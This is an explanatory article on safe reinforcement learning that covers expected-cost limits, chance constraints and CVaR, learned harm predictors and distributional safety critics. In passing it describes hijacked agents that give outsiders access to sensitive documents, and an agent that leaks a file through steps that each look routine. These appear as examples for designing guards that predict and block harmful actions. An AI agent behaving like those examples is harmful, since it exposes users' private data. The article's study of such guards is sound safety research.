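# Chance constraints and conditional value-at-risk with learned harm predictors

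## Limits on harm when harm must be predicted

Constrained decision-making studies how to pursue a goal under a limit on harm. For example, a delivery robot should be quick but seldom hit anything, and a software agent should finish its tasks but seldom send a private file to a stranger. Engineers express the goal as a reward to maximise and the harm as a cost to keep below a budget. Researchers developed most of the theory for problems where the decision-maker knew the distribution of harm or could at least draw samples from it. In many current systems nobody knows that distribution, so engineers use a trained model, called a harm predictor, in its place. The predictor takes a proposed action, response or plan and returns a probability or severity of harm, which the software compares with the budget.

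### Policies, costs and the expected-cost limit

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from the results of its own behaviour. At each step the agent is in some state s and takes an action a. Its policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The action earns a reward r(s, a), incurs a cost c(s, a) of zero or more, and leads to a new state. The cost measures harm, either as a yes or no, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, or as an amount, such as money lost. An episode is one run from start to finish. Its total cost C is the sum of the step costs, and its total reward R is the sum of the step rewards.

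A Markov decision process consists of the states, the actions, the rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, on the assumption that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process adds the cost function and a budget d. The usual problem is then

maximise E[R] over all policies π, subject to E[C] ≤ d,

where E is the average over the episodes that the policy would produce. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing a safety constraint and count this one among the most popular. They put its popularity down to convenience. Expected cost has the same mathematical structure as expected reward, so an algorithm can fold the two into one number and reuse the machinery it already has.

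A Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 turns cost into a deduction from reward, so the agent maximises E[R] − λ(E[C] − d), where R is reward, C is cost and d is the cost budget. During training, the algorithm raises λ when measured cost exceeds the budget and lowers it when cost is below the budget.

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) interprets the multiplier λ as the penalty for violating the constraint. λ can also change after training. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), λ starts at zero in each new deployment and rises after every episode that exceeds the cost limit, making the next episode more cautious. The early episodes therefore run with little or no restraint from the multiplier, which is tolerable if the harm is minor, such as a scraped bumper, but less so if it is a mistaken wire transfer.

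The method dates back at least to *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint* (Beutler and Ross, 1985), which was motivated by computer and communication networks, where a limit might apply to the frequency of system crashes. For systems with finitely many states, and under a mild condition on which states the system can reach, Beutler and Ross proved that an optimal policy exists whenever some policy can meet the limit. This optimal policy is either a fixed rule or a mix of two fixed rules, with a biased coin flip determining which one to follow at each step. The coin flip is needed because the limit applies to an average, so a fixed rule that breaks the limit by itself can still be one of the two rules in a mix that meets it exactly.

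### Why an average can hide severe harm

The same arithmetic lets many harmless episodes offset a few very harmful ones. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) give an example in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, with a budget of 25 per episode. A policy incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100, four times the budget, in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, which is within budget. The multiplier does not help because its update depends only on the gap between the average and the budget, so two policies with the same average get the same correction however their costs are distributed.

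Tetteh and Fleming also tested five standard algorithms based on the expected-cost limit. They trained the algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with hazards to avoid, then ran each trained policy for 100 episodes. Across the nine reported combinations of algorithm and task, the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget.

That range overstates how misleading the ordinary average was, though. In eight of the nine combinations the average was over budget too, so anyone checking it would have seen a problem. The exception was an algorithm called constrained policy optimization on the easiest task. Its average cost was 19, under the budget of 25, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. It also earned a reward of only about 3, while the best algorithms earned 25.

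A limit on average harm is suitable for wasted electricity, where the average determines what the operator pays, but not for injuries or irreversible data leaks, where safe runs do nothing for a person harmed in another run. This problem motivates *SteinGate* (2026) and *BCPPO* (2026), two recent methods for training safer policies. The two standard alternatives are the chance constraint, which caps the probability that harm exceeds a set level, and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which caps the average harm over a chosen share of the worst cases. Both depend on the rare, severe end of the harm distribution, where a learned estimate has the least data behind it.

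### What harm predictors put out

Harm predictors differ in what their output means, and the differences decide which constraints the output can support.

The simplest harm predictor is a classifier that outputs a number between 0 and 1. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses one for agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. Its Guardian model takes the user's goal, the current screen, the recent history and a proposed action, and returns a risk score for that action. Feng and colleagues trained it on actions labelled harmful or harmless. Because harmful actions are rare, the training loss gives them extra weight ω, which inflates the scores. If the true risk is p, the score that minimises the loss is ωp / (ωp + 1 − p). With a weight of 10, an action with a true risk of 1% would get a score of about 9%. *CORA* sets the cut-off from labelled cases rather than comparing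 the raw score with the budget. More generally, a classifier's scores may rank actions correctly without being calibrated, that is, without matching the observed frequency of harm.

Some harms take several steps, and a classifier that looks at one action at a time can miss them. In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to that folder, with each step looking routine. Their guard keeps a running summary of everything the agent has done. Before each action, it predicts the chance that the action is itself hazardous and a score for risk building up, then passes, holds or blocks the action. The build-up score was trained on targets that equal 1 at the hazardous step and are smaller for steps further before it. The guard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of the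 unsafe multi-step runs. The build-up score is useful as a warning level but is not meant as a probability.

A severity score measures how bad the harm is. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, compares two hijacked agents. One saved an attacker's note to a file that only the agent could read, and the other gave an outsider standing access to a sensitive document. Both would get the same yes-or-no label. His seven-level scale runs from no harmful effect to a chain of escalating actions. It ranks actions by whether anyone could undo them, whether they reached another party and whether they expanded someone's privileges. He graded actions after the agents had taken them, but a predictor could learn to forecast these levels.

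*CAPSafe* (2026), a benchmark for household robots and other embodied agents, scores the severity of each hazard by averaging ratings from 1 to 10 given by two language models, and sorts the hazards into four degrees. Human judges, shown 30 pairs of hazards from different degrees, agreed about which was worse in 93.3% of cases. This is decent evidence for the order of the scores, but it does not establish the distances between them. Expected cost and CVaR both depend on those distances, because an average of severities means little unless an 8 is twice as bad as a 4. The same problem applies to cost models, which are trained on human judgements to score a language model's replies for harm.

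A safety critic looks further ahead. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained a network to estimate the probability that a robot will eventually fail, by falling over or dropping what it holds, if it takes action a in state s and then carries on with its policy. An ordinary classifier could label the present moment as safe or unsafe. The critic has to reason about later moments as well, so it learns from its own next estimate:

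Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)].

Here I(s) is 1 if the robot has already failed and 0 otherwise, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. At run time, the robot's policy gives zero probability to any action whose Q exceeds a threshold.

Because this formula discounts future failures, a constraint based on it gives distant ones less weight. With γ at 0.99, a failure that is certain to happen 70 steps from now counts as a probability of about 0.49. The estimate also depends on what the policy does next, so a careful step can be rated dangerous if the critic learned from reckless policies. Srinivasan and colleagues addressed this by training the critic on behaviour that the critic itself had already restricted. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) deliberately biases the estimate upwards to build in a safety margin. Other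 safety critics predict the total future cost instead of the probability of failure.

The most ambitious kind of predictor is a Bayesian posterior over models of the world. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider a set of theories that each fit the data to some degree and imply their own probability of harm for the proposed action. Weighting these probabilities by the plausibility of each theory gives an average prediction, which can mislead. For example, if one theory has a plausibility of 90% and puts the probability of harm at 0.1%, and the other has a plausibility of 10% and puts it at 8%, the average is 0.89%. This is just under a 1% budget but far from what either theory predicts.

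Bengio and colleagues propose choosing a cautious but still plausible theory by picking the one with the largest product of plausibility and predicted harm. Here that is the second theory, and the action is rejected because of its 8% harm estimate. They prove that, with enough data, the cautious estimate is at least as high as the true risk, provided that the observations are independent draws from the true process and the true theory had some weight from the start. They do not establish how much data is enough. Computing such a posterior for a world of realistic size is also well beyond present methods, so the proposal is closer to a standard for judging predictors that need less computation than to something an engineer can install.

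### True risk, predicted risk and stated confidence

Each of these kinds of guard involves three separate quantities, and much of the trouble with learned guards comes from confusing them. Binary harm, where an action either causes harm or does not, is enough to consider here.

The true risk p is the probability that the action causes harm in the situation where the agent takes it. An observer sees a single outcome, harm or no harm, so they can estimate p only by pooling many cases that seem alike.

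The predicted risk p̂ is the harm predictor's output. It is always available and may be wrong in either direction.

The predictor also outputs a stated confidence, which describes how far p̂ could be from p. It may be an interval, an upper bound, or the spread among several models. A system turns it into a margin m, which should be wide where the predictor is unsure.

The people who set a harm budget δ care about p, so they write the constraint as p ≤ δ, but the software can only check whether p̂ + m ≤ δ. If p̂ + m ≥ p, passing the check implies that the constraint holds. Otherwise, the check can pass even when p exceeds δ.

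In some settings the margin comes with a proof. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, study problems with finitely many states and actions, in which the learner can sample the consequences of any action any number of times. They use the samples to build a set of transition probabilities that very likely contains the true ones. They then compute the highest violation probability that the set allows and require this bound to stay below a tightened budget. If no policy passes, the algorithm returns "unresolved". The stated confidence has a precise meaning because it follows from the number of samples.

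Neural networks provide no measure of uncertainty as firm as this. A common substitute is to train several networks on the same problem, use their mean as the prediction and treat their disagreement as the uncertainty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this method for models of how the world responds to actions. Disagreement is a sensible warning that an input is unfamiliar, but networks trained on the same incomplete data can agree and all be wrong, which leaves the smallest margin where the largest is needed. *BCPPO* uses the spread of an ensemble to mark cost predictions that are sensitive to training, and explicitly does not interpret the spread as a probability of extreme cost.

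### An agent with a 1% harm budget

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions a day, such as emails, file changes and small payments. A learned guard predicts each action's probability of harm before it runs, and the harm budget δ is 1%. The agent carries out an action if the predicted probability plus the margin is at most 1%, and otherwise passes it to a person. Feng and colleagues use a similar set-up, in which users choose their own budget and the worked example also uses 1%. Their system instead sends rejected actions to another model, which chooses between asking the user, thinking again and aborting.

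If the agent carried out all 10,000 actions and each had a true risk of exactly 1%, it would cause 100 harmful outcomes a day on average, even though every action stayed within the limit. An operator who wanted at most a 1% chance of any harm in the whole day would have to limit the risk of each action to about one in a million.

Suppose the guard estimates that an email has a 0.4% risk of harm, with a margin of 0.3%. The total of 0.7% is under the limit, so the email goes out. A payment with an estimated risk of 0.8% and a margin of 0.5% totals 1.3%, which is over the limit, so it waits for a person. If the email's true risk was 3%, the guard violated the constraint even though the email passed its check. The email will most likely do no harm even at that risk, so nobody notices the violation.

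If the guard allows 9,000 actions in a day with an average predicted risk of 0.5%, its predictions amount to 45 harmful outcomes, half of the 90 that a 1% rate would allow. If the true risk of those actions averages 1.5%, the expected number is 135. The guard's log would look the same in both cases, so someone has to label the outcomes of the actions to detect the difference. Some harms, such as a leaked document, may not come to light for months.

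## Chance constraints and conditional value-at-risk defined and compared

The 1% limit on the agent's emails and payments is a chance constraint in its simplest form, because each action either causes harm or does not. The general form also covers harm that varies in amount. Let C be the cost of an action or an episode, t a limit on that cost, and δ the harm budget. The constraint is then

P(C > t) ≤ δ.

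A chance constraint allows the cost to exceed t with probability at most δ. Only harms above t count, so setting t = 0 counts every harm.

Chance constraints come from operations research, where *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) applied them to planning over time under uncertainty. Charnes and Cooper (1963), in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, looked for conditions under which a planner can rewrite such a problem without random variables. For example, if the cost follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it has at most a 5% chance of exceeding t exactly when μ + 1.645σ ≤ t. If the planner has the distribution wrong, the true chance may exceed 5% even when this inequality holds.

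### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

Finance has its own version of the chance constraint. The value-at-risk (VaR) at tail share α is the lowest cost level that C exceeds with probability at most α:

VaR_α(C) = min { z : P(C > z) ≤ α }.

If the cost is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100, the 5% VaR is 95, because five of the hundred possible costs are higher. The survey *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) explains that requiring VaR_α(C) ≤ t is the same as requiring P(C > t) ≤ α. Many papers label VaR by its confidence level, so their 95% VaR is the 5% VaR here.

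VaR does not depend on how large the costs beyond it are. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, point out that it gives the smallest loss in a specified share of worst cases, which they find a strange thing for a risk manager to want to know. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, likewise objects that a chance constraint's probability limit alone does not distinguish an inconvenience from a disaster.

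Suppose two policies each cause no harm with probability 0.96. In the remaining 4% of cases, the mild policy causes 10 units of harm and the severe policy causes 1,000. Both satisfy a chance constraint that limits the probability of any harm to 5%, and both have a 5% VaR of 0.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) separates them, because it is the average cost over the worst share α of cases. In the example with costs from 1 to 100, the 5% CVaR is 98, the average of the top five. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed that it equals

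CVaR_α(C) = min over s of { s + E[max(C − s, 0)] / α }.

Here s is a trial threshold, and the second term is the expected excess of the cost over s, divided by α. Raising s by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and reduces the second by P(C > s)/α times that amount. The total therefore falls while P(C > s) is greater than α, and stops falling once s reaches the VaR. At that point the second term is the average excess over s in the worst α share of outcomes, so adding s gives the average cost in that share.

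For the mild policy the best s is 0, and the formula gives 0.04 × 10 / 0.05 = 8. For the severe policy it gives 800.

The CVaR for the mild policy is 8 rather than 10 because only 4% of cases are harmful, so the worst 5% includes one percentage point of harmless cases. A common shortcut averages every cost at or above the VaR instead of splitting the cases at the threshold. The mild policy's VaR is 0, so the shortcut averages all its costs and gives 0.4, the ordinary mean. Acerbi and Tasche show that the shortcut is valid for continuous distributions but not in general. Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed a continuous distribution in their first paper and extended the definition to discrete losses in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002).

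The formula's main advantage is that an engineer with N sampled costs can replace the expectation with an average over the samples and minimise over s, without first finding the VaR. The minimising s gives the VaR.

### Why a CVaR limit is stricter

A policy that satisfies CVaR_α(C) ≤ t also satisfies the chance constraint P(C > t) ≤ α. If it didn't, C would exceed t in more than a fraction α of cases. C would then exceed t throughout the worst fraction α, so its average over those cases would also exceed t, which contradicts the CVaR limit.

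A policy can meet the chance constraint and still violate the CVaR limit. With t = 20, the severe policy's cost exceeds 20 only 4% of the time, so it satisfies the 5% chance constraint, but its CVaR is 800. With t = 0, the CVaR limit would rule out any policy that ever caused harm, so the limit is useful only with a positive t.

Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, show why the CVaR constraint is stricter than the chance constraint. The probability P(C > t) is the average of a step function, which is 0 for costs up to t and 1 for costs above it. Step functions are hard to optimise, so they looked for convex functions that never fall below the step. The tightest one, up to a choice of scale, is the ramp max(0, 1 + (C − t)/u), which starts to rise at t − u. Requiring the average of the ramp to be at most α for some u gives the CVaR constraint,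 with s = t − u. This is stricter because the ramp is already positive for costs within u below t, where the step is 0, and keeps rising with costs above t, where the step stays at 1.

How much stricter the CVaR constraint is depends on the tail of the cost distribution. For normally distributed costs with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the 5% CVaR is μ + 2.06σ, so limiting it to t is equivalent to limiting the probability of a cost above t to about 2%. If the probability of exceeding a cost z falls as 1/z², a much heavier tail, the equivalent probability limit is 1.25%.

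Strictness of this kind can rule out better decisions that still satisfy the chance constraint. Nemirovski and Shapiro tested a related approximation, which replaces the ramp with an exponential curve and is looser but easier to compute. They used it to divide money among 65 simulated assets, seeking the highest profit level that the portfolio would miss at most 5% of the time. The method chose a portfolio with a target of 5.86%, which it missed in only 0.2% of simulations. When they entered a budget of 30% instead of 5%, the target rose to 6.89% and the portfolio missed it 4.3% of the time, still within the intended 5% limit. They could tune the method this way because they could simulate from the true distribution, which an engineer with only a learned harm predictor cannot do.

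### Yes-or-no harm and graded harm

For binary harm the extra strictness is all that CVaR adds. Let C be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If p is at least α, the worst share α consists entirely of harmful cases and averages 1. If p is smaller, harmful cases make up a fraction p/α of it. So

CVaR_α(C) = min(1, p/α).

A limit CVaR_α(C) ≤ c, with c below 1, is therefore the same as p ≤ αc. With α at 5% and c at 0.2, it is a 1% chance constraint. *CC-VPSTO* (2024), a paper on planning robot motion, derives this equivalence and describes the CVaR version as a stronger safety guarantee. It is stronger only because it allows a lower probability of harm, and an operator could do the same by choosing a smaller δ. CVaR also cannot exceed 1, so when α is 5%, it is 1 for both a 6% and a 60% risk of harm.

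Setting s to 0 in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula gives a related bound for graded harm, CVaR_α(C) ≤ E[C]/α, which holds for any nonnegative cost C and also appears in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026). Limiting the expected cost to αt therefore guarantees a CVaR of at most t, though this limit is usually much stricter than necessary. For binary harm with p ≤ α, the two sides of the inequality are equal.

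Some people find CVaR unintuitive as a limit on failure, and two papers support their view. *ConstrainedZero* (2024), a planning method for agents that cannot fully observe their surroundings, argues that users can readily define a chance constraint because it is a target failure probability, which aviation and finance often already require. *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly recommends VaR where there is a well-defined failure state. For example, if an aircraft either crashes or lands, "a crash in at most one flight in ten million" is a clear limit, while "an average of at most 0.2 crashes per flight in the worst 5% of flights" is a roundabout way of stating a 1% limit.

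One counterargument is that few harms are really binary. *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost* (2021) calls CVaR intuitive because an average over the worst cases has a plain meaning when costs differ in size. This is compatible with using chance constraints for binary harms. *Stochastic Programming with Probability* (2007) assigns probability constraints to qualitative failure, where something either works or does not, and measures such as CVaR to quantitative failure.

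Leaks caused by an agent that handles files can range from a single address to a customer database. When severity varies this much, CVaR is the better measure, unless the predictor's severity scores only rank the harms. In that case, it is safer to use several chance constraints at different severity levels, an approach Rockafellar describes. An operator might allow any harm 5% of the time but a severity score above 100 only 0.1% of the time, which would accept the mild policy and reject the severe one. This approach needs only the order of the harms and a cut-off for each level, but it keeps the mathematical drawbacks of chance constraints.

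### Convexity and coherence

Those drawbacks appear when an optimiser searches for a good decision. Suppose an operator can divide a job between two tools that fail independently. Either tool, given the whole job, causes 10 units of harm with probability 4% and none otherwise. A tool given half the job causes half as much harm when it fails. Using either tool alone satisfies a chance constraint that limits the probability of any harm to 5%. If the tools share the job, the probability of some harm is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, which violates the constraint. The operator may therefore use either tool alone but not both together.

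This set is not convex, because it does not contain every mixture of its members. An optimiser that moves in small steps could not get from one permitted decision to the other. The 5% CVaR is 8 for either tool alone and 5.16 for an even split, so a CVaR limit that permits each tool alone also permits the split. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that CVaR is convex if the cost in every scenario is a convex function of the decision, so any local minimum is a global one.

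The same property matters when costs add up. Researchers in finance call a risk measure coherent if it meets four conditions:

- A policy that never costs less than another does not get a lower risk.
- Adding a fixed cost raises the risk by that amount.
- Doubling every cost doubles the risk.
- The risk of a sum is at most the sum of the risks.

VaR fails the last condition, called subadditivity. If each tool does a full job, their VaRs are both 0, but the VaR of the total is 10. Their CVaRs are both 8, and the CVaR of the total is 10.32, which is below the sum of 16. Acerbi and Tasche give the example of a bank whose branches each hold enough capital for their own risk. If the risk measure is subadditive, a regulator can be confident that the bank as a whole also holds enough. VaR doesn't guarantee this. Someone who runs several agents could likewise bound their total CVaR by giving each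 agent a CVaR limit, however their failures are related.

Acerbi and Tasche go further and refuse to call VaR a risk measure. Their position is too strong for some kinds of harm. Splitting the job between the two tools makes harm almost twice as frequent and usually half as large, which is an improvement only if harm half as large is also half as bad. If a company loses its licence after any breach, the chance constraint correctly rules out the split.

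Convexity also helps less with neural networks, because the cost of an episode is not a convex function of a network's weights. CVaR's remaining practical benefit is its smoothness, which helps when probabilities are estimated with small errors. For example, if the probability of a cost of 10 rises from 4.9% to 5.1%, the 5% VaR jumps from 0 to 10, while the CVaR moves from 9.8 to 10.

### CVaR as a worst case over reweightings

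CVaR has a second formula, its dual form, which does not mention a tail. Suppose somebody may change the probabilities of the outcomes in order to make the average cost as high as possible, but may not multiply any outcome's probability by more than 1/α. The new probabilities must still add up to 1. The highest average they can reach is the CVaR:

CVaR_α(C) = max { E_q[C] : q ≤ p/α },

where p is the original distribution and q the new one. With α at 5%, the largest permitted factor is 20. For the mild policy, this raises the 4% probability of harm to 80%, leaves 20% for the harmless outcome, and gives an average of 8.

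The best reweighting assigns the maximum allowed probability to the worst outcomes, then to the next worst, until the total reaches 1. This happens exactly when it has covered the worst share α, so the two formulas agree. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) derives the same result for utilities, where low values are bad and the signs are reversed.

In the dual form, α also controls how much the outcome probabilities can be reweighted. With α = 1, no reweighting is possible and CVaR is the ordinary mean. As α shrinks, the set of permitted distributions grows and CVaR approaches the worst possible cost. A CVaR limit restricts the average cost under every distribution in that set, so it is a natural way to guard against distribution shift. It protects only against changes in how often known outcomes occur, because reweighting cannot give a positive probability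 to an outcome that had none.

### Limits on a step and limits on a whole run

These definitions don't specify whether C is the cost of one action or of a whole episode, and the difference can be very large. If an episode has 25 steps, and each has a 10% risk of failure given that no earlier step has failed, the agent completes the episode without failure with probability 0.9²⁵, or about 7%. The episode therefore has about a 93% chance of failure, even though every step satisfies a 10% limit.

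*ConstrainedZero* therefore applies its threshold to a policy's execution risk, which is the probability that the policy fails at some point from now on, rather than to an action's immediate failure probability. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) likewise limits the probability that the total cost of a run exceeds a set level. A different family of algorithms exists for training against whole-run limits, which is difficult because each run provides only one outcome.

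Another approach is to derive the per-step limits from the whole-run budget. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, distinguish an individual chance constraint, which concerns a single requirement, from a joint one, which limits the probability that any of several requirements fails. Joint constraints go back to *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* (Miller and Wagner, 1965). A limit on the probability of failure anywhere in a 25-step run is a joint constraint with 25 requirements, and a limit on the probability that a single action leaks data, loses money or deletes files is also a joint constraint.

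The usual tool is the union bound. The probability that at least one of m failures occurs is at most the sum of their separate probabilities:

P(F₁ or F₂ or … or F_m) ≤ P(F₁) + P(F₂) + … + P(F_m).

An engineer can give each requirement a share of the risk budget δ, and the joint constraint holds if each requirement's probability of violation stays within its share. Nemirovski and Shapiro suggest equal shares, δ/m for m requirements, as the simplest choice. Optimising the shares would often be better, but it makes their approximation nonconvex.

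The union bound holds however the failures are related, but how conservative it is depends on that relationship. A 10% risk budget split evenly over 25 steps allows 0.4% per step. If the failures are independent, the true risk of the run is 9.5%, close to the budget. If all 25 failures have one common cause and always happen together, the true risk is 0.4%, and the agent has been 25 times more cautious than necessary. Failures in one episode often share a cause, such as an instruction that the agent misread at the start.

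Rockafellar mentions another way to avoid this waste, which is to take the largest of the separate harms and constrain the probability that it exceeds a limit. This requires putting harms measured in different units, such as dollars lost and records exposed, on a common scale.

*DiffCVaR* (2026) divides a robot's run into short intervals and imposes a CVaR limit on the controller in each. Each limit bounds the probability that the robot becomes unsafe during that interval, given that it has been safe so far. The proof combines these bounds into one for the whole run.

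For costs that add up over a run, subadditivity bounds the CVaR of the total, much as the union bound does for chance constraints. If the CVaR of each of 25 step costs is at most t/25, the CVaR of their total is at most t. This holds only if every CVaR is computed from the start of the run, before any outcomes are known.

### Time inconsistency

Recomputing CVaR partway through a run can reverse a decision even when nothing unexpected has happened. Suppose a software agent is moving a database and a fault interrupts 5% of runs. After a fault, the agent can either roll back, with a guaranteed loss of 10, or continue, with a 90% chance of no loss and a 10% chance of losing 50. Runs without a fault have no loss.

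Before the run starts, the worst 5% of cases are the runs with a fault. Their average cost is 10 if the agent plans to roll back and 5 if it plans to press on, so pressing on has the lower 5% CVaR. When the agent recomputes the 5% CVaR after a fault, rolling back still has a value of 10, but pressing on has a value of 50 because the worst 5% of its outcomes all cost 50. The agent now prefers to roll back, although the original calculation included the fault. If the limit is 8, the plan to press on meets the limit at the start but exceeds it after the fault.

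This is called time inconsistency, and it affects any CVaR applied to the total cost of a run and then recomputed along the way. Comparing failure probabilities avoids this problem. Pressing on is less likely to cause harm both before the run (0.5% against 5%) and after the fault (10% against 100%). Whether pressing on is permitted can still change, since it meets a 1% limit at the start but exceeds it after the fault.

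Recomputing the CVaR during a run can also be too lenient. Suppose a run leads with equal probability to one of two states. In the first, the cost is always 8. In the second, it is 10 with probability 4% and otherwise 0, as under the mild policy. The 5% CVaR is 8 in both states, so an agent that recomputes it on arrival always meets a limit of 8. Measured from the start, the CVaR is 8.8, because the worst 5% of all runs consists of the 2% that cost 10 and another 3% that cost 8.

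One remedy is for the agent to fix the threshold s at the start, track the cost so far, and minimise the expected excess of the total over s. This is an ordinary expectation, so later choices agree with the original plan. In the database example s is 0, and continuing remains the better choice after the fault, with an expected cost of 5 against 10. An operator might still object to the agent taking a 10% risk of a severe cost at that point, even though the risk was only 0.5% when the run began.

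The other remedy is to nest the risk measure. Working backwards from the end, the agent applies CVaR at each step to the immediate cost plus the risk already calculated for the next step. Its choices are then consistent, and in the example it always rolls back. But the nested value is harder to explain, an objection that *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost* raises against recursive measures in general. Pressing on has a nested CVaR of 50 at the start, although the worst 5% of runs cost only 5 on average. In the dual form, each of the two layers may multiply probabilities by up to 20, so together they may multiply them by up to 400, and each further layer raises that limit by another factor of 20.

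## Learning the tail of the cost distribution in safe reinforcement learning

To stay within a CVaR limit, an agent must estimate before each action the average cost of the worst share of possible futures. Measuring this in a simulator, by repeating every action thousands of times from the same state, would be far too slow, and the results would change whenever the policy changed. Researchers therefore train a distributional critic, a safety critic that predicts the whole distribution of future cost instead of only its mean.

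### Building a distribution from one-step costs

Let Z(s, a) be the total discounted cost of taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Z is random, and it has the same distribution as the cost of the first step plus the discounted cost of everything after it:

Z(s, a) = c(s, a) + γZ(s′, a′).

Suppose an action costs 1 and leads to a state where the remaining cost is 0 with probability 90% and 20 with probability 10%. Ignoring the discount γ, the total cost is 1 with probability 90% and 21 with probability 10%.

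This equation lets the critic learn from single steps without waiting for episodes to end, a technique known as bootstrapping. A typical algorithm repeats five steps:

1. The agent acts and stores the state, action, reward, cost and next state in a replay buffer, a large memory of past steps.
2. The algorithm draws a batch of stored steps. For each one, the current policy picks an action in the next state, and the critic predicts the distribution of cost from there on.
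3. The algorithm multiplies that predicted cost by γ and adds the observed cost c. The result is the target.
4. It adjusts the critic so that its prediction for the original state and action moves towards the target.
5. It computes a CVaR from the critic's prediction, changes the policy to get more reward and a lower CVaR, and updates the Lagrange multiplier λ.

The single cost c is the only observed harm in the target. The rest of the target is the critic's own prediction.

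### Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic

An early algorithm of this kind, which later papers often use as a baseline, comes from Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*. The name stands for Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic. Its critic assumes that future cost follows a normal, or Gaussian, distribution, so it needs only two networks, one for the mean Q and one for the variance V. The target for the mean is c + γQ′, where the prime marks the next step. The variance follows from the equation for Z, and for a known step cost it simplifies to

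V = γ²(E[V′] + Var[Q′]).

The first term is the uncertainty that will remain after the next step. The second comes from not yet knowing which next state the agent will reach. The CVaR then has a simple formula:

CVaR_α = Q + k_α√V.

The factor k_α depends only on the tail share α. It is about 0.2 for the worst 90% of cases, 0.8 for the worst half and 1.75 for the worst tenth, so a smaller tail share gives variance more weight.

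The multiplier responds to this estimated CVaR instead of the average cost. Yang and colleagues define a safe policy as one whose CVaR stays within the limit at every step. But the update uses a single multiplier and averages the CVaR over situations drawn from the replay buffer, so low estimates in some situations can offset high ones in others.

Yang and colleagues tested their algorithm on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal while avoiding a hazard. Each step inside the hazard had a cost of 1, and the limit was 15 per episode. They trained each method with three random seeds, then ran its policies for 300 episodes in total. A standard algorithm that constrained expected cost met the limit on average, with a mean cost of 14.3, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 141.8. With α at 10%, their algorithm reduced the average for the worst tenth to 14.3 and the overall mean to 1.4.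 Its average return was also lower, at −0.43 compared with 0.27 for the standard algorithm.

This is a large improvement in the tail, but the result is only just under the limit. The 14.3 is an average over 30 episodes, so 21 more steps in the hazard in total would have put it over. Those 30 episodes also account for nearly all the cost in the 300 runs. The distribution is nothing like a bell curve, because about 90% of the runs have a cost near zero and the rest are far above that.

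### Replacing the Gaussian with quantiles

A Gaussian can have the right mean and variance and still give the wrong tail. Suppose an action causes 1,000 units of harm with probability 1% and none otherwise. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is about 99.5. The Gaussian formula gives a 5% CVaR of 215, slightly above the true value of 200, but a 1% CVaR of 275, far below the true value of 1,000. Checking the approximation only at 5% would miss this underestimate.

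Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Refined Risk Management in Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Distributional Safety Critic*, replaced the Gaussian with an implicit quantile network, partly because of this underestimation of the tail. The network takes a fraction τ between 0 and 1 as an extra input and estimates the cost that a share τ of outcomes will fall below. With τ at 0.95, for example, it estimates the 5% VaR.

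The network learns these levels from a lopsided penalty. For each stored step, the algorithm draws two random fractions, τ and τ′, and computes the error

c + γZ_τ′(s′, a′) − Z_τ(s, a),

where Z_τ is the network's output for fraction τ. A positive error means that the estimate was too low, and it gets weight τ. A negative error gets weight 1 − τ. At τ = 0.95, a target above the estimate pulls it up 19 times as hard as a target below pulls it down. The two pulls balance when 19 out of 20 targets lie below, which is the definition of the 95% quantile. (In practice the algorithm smooths the penalty for small errors, which shifts the balance slightly.) To estimate the CVaR, the algorithm draws several fractions between 1 − α and 1 and averages the network's outputs.

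A large enough quantile network can represent a cost distribution of any shape. In Yang and colleagues' tests on Safety Gym, a standard set of simulated navigation tasks, the quantile version had the best safety results of the methods compared. However, a quantile critic has to learn its highest quantiles from the few targets with costs that high, whereas a Gaussian critic extrapolates from ordinary costs to extreme ones, perhaps wrongly.

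### Learning from data that older policies collected

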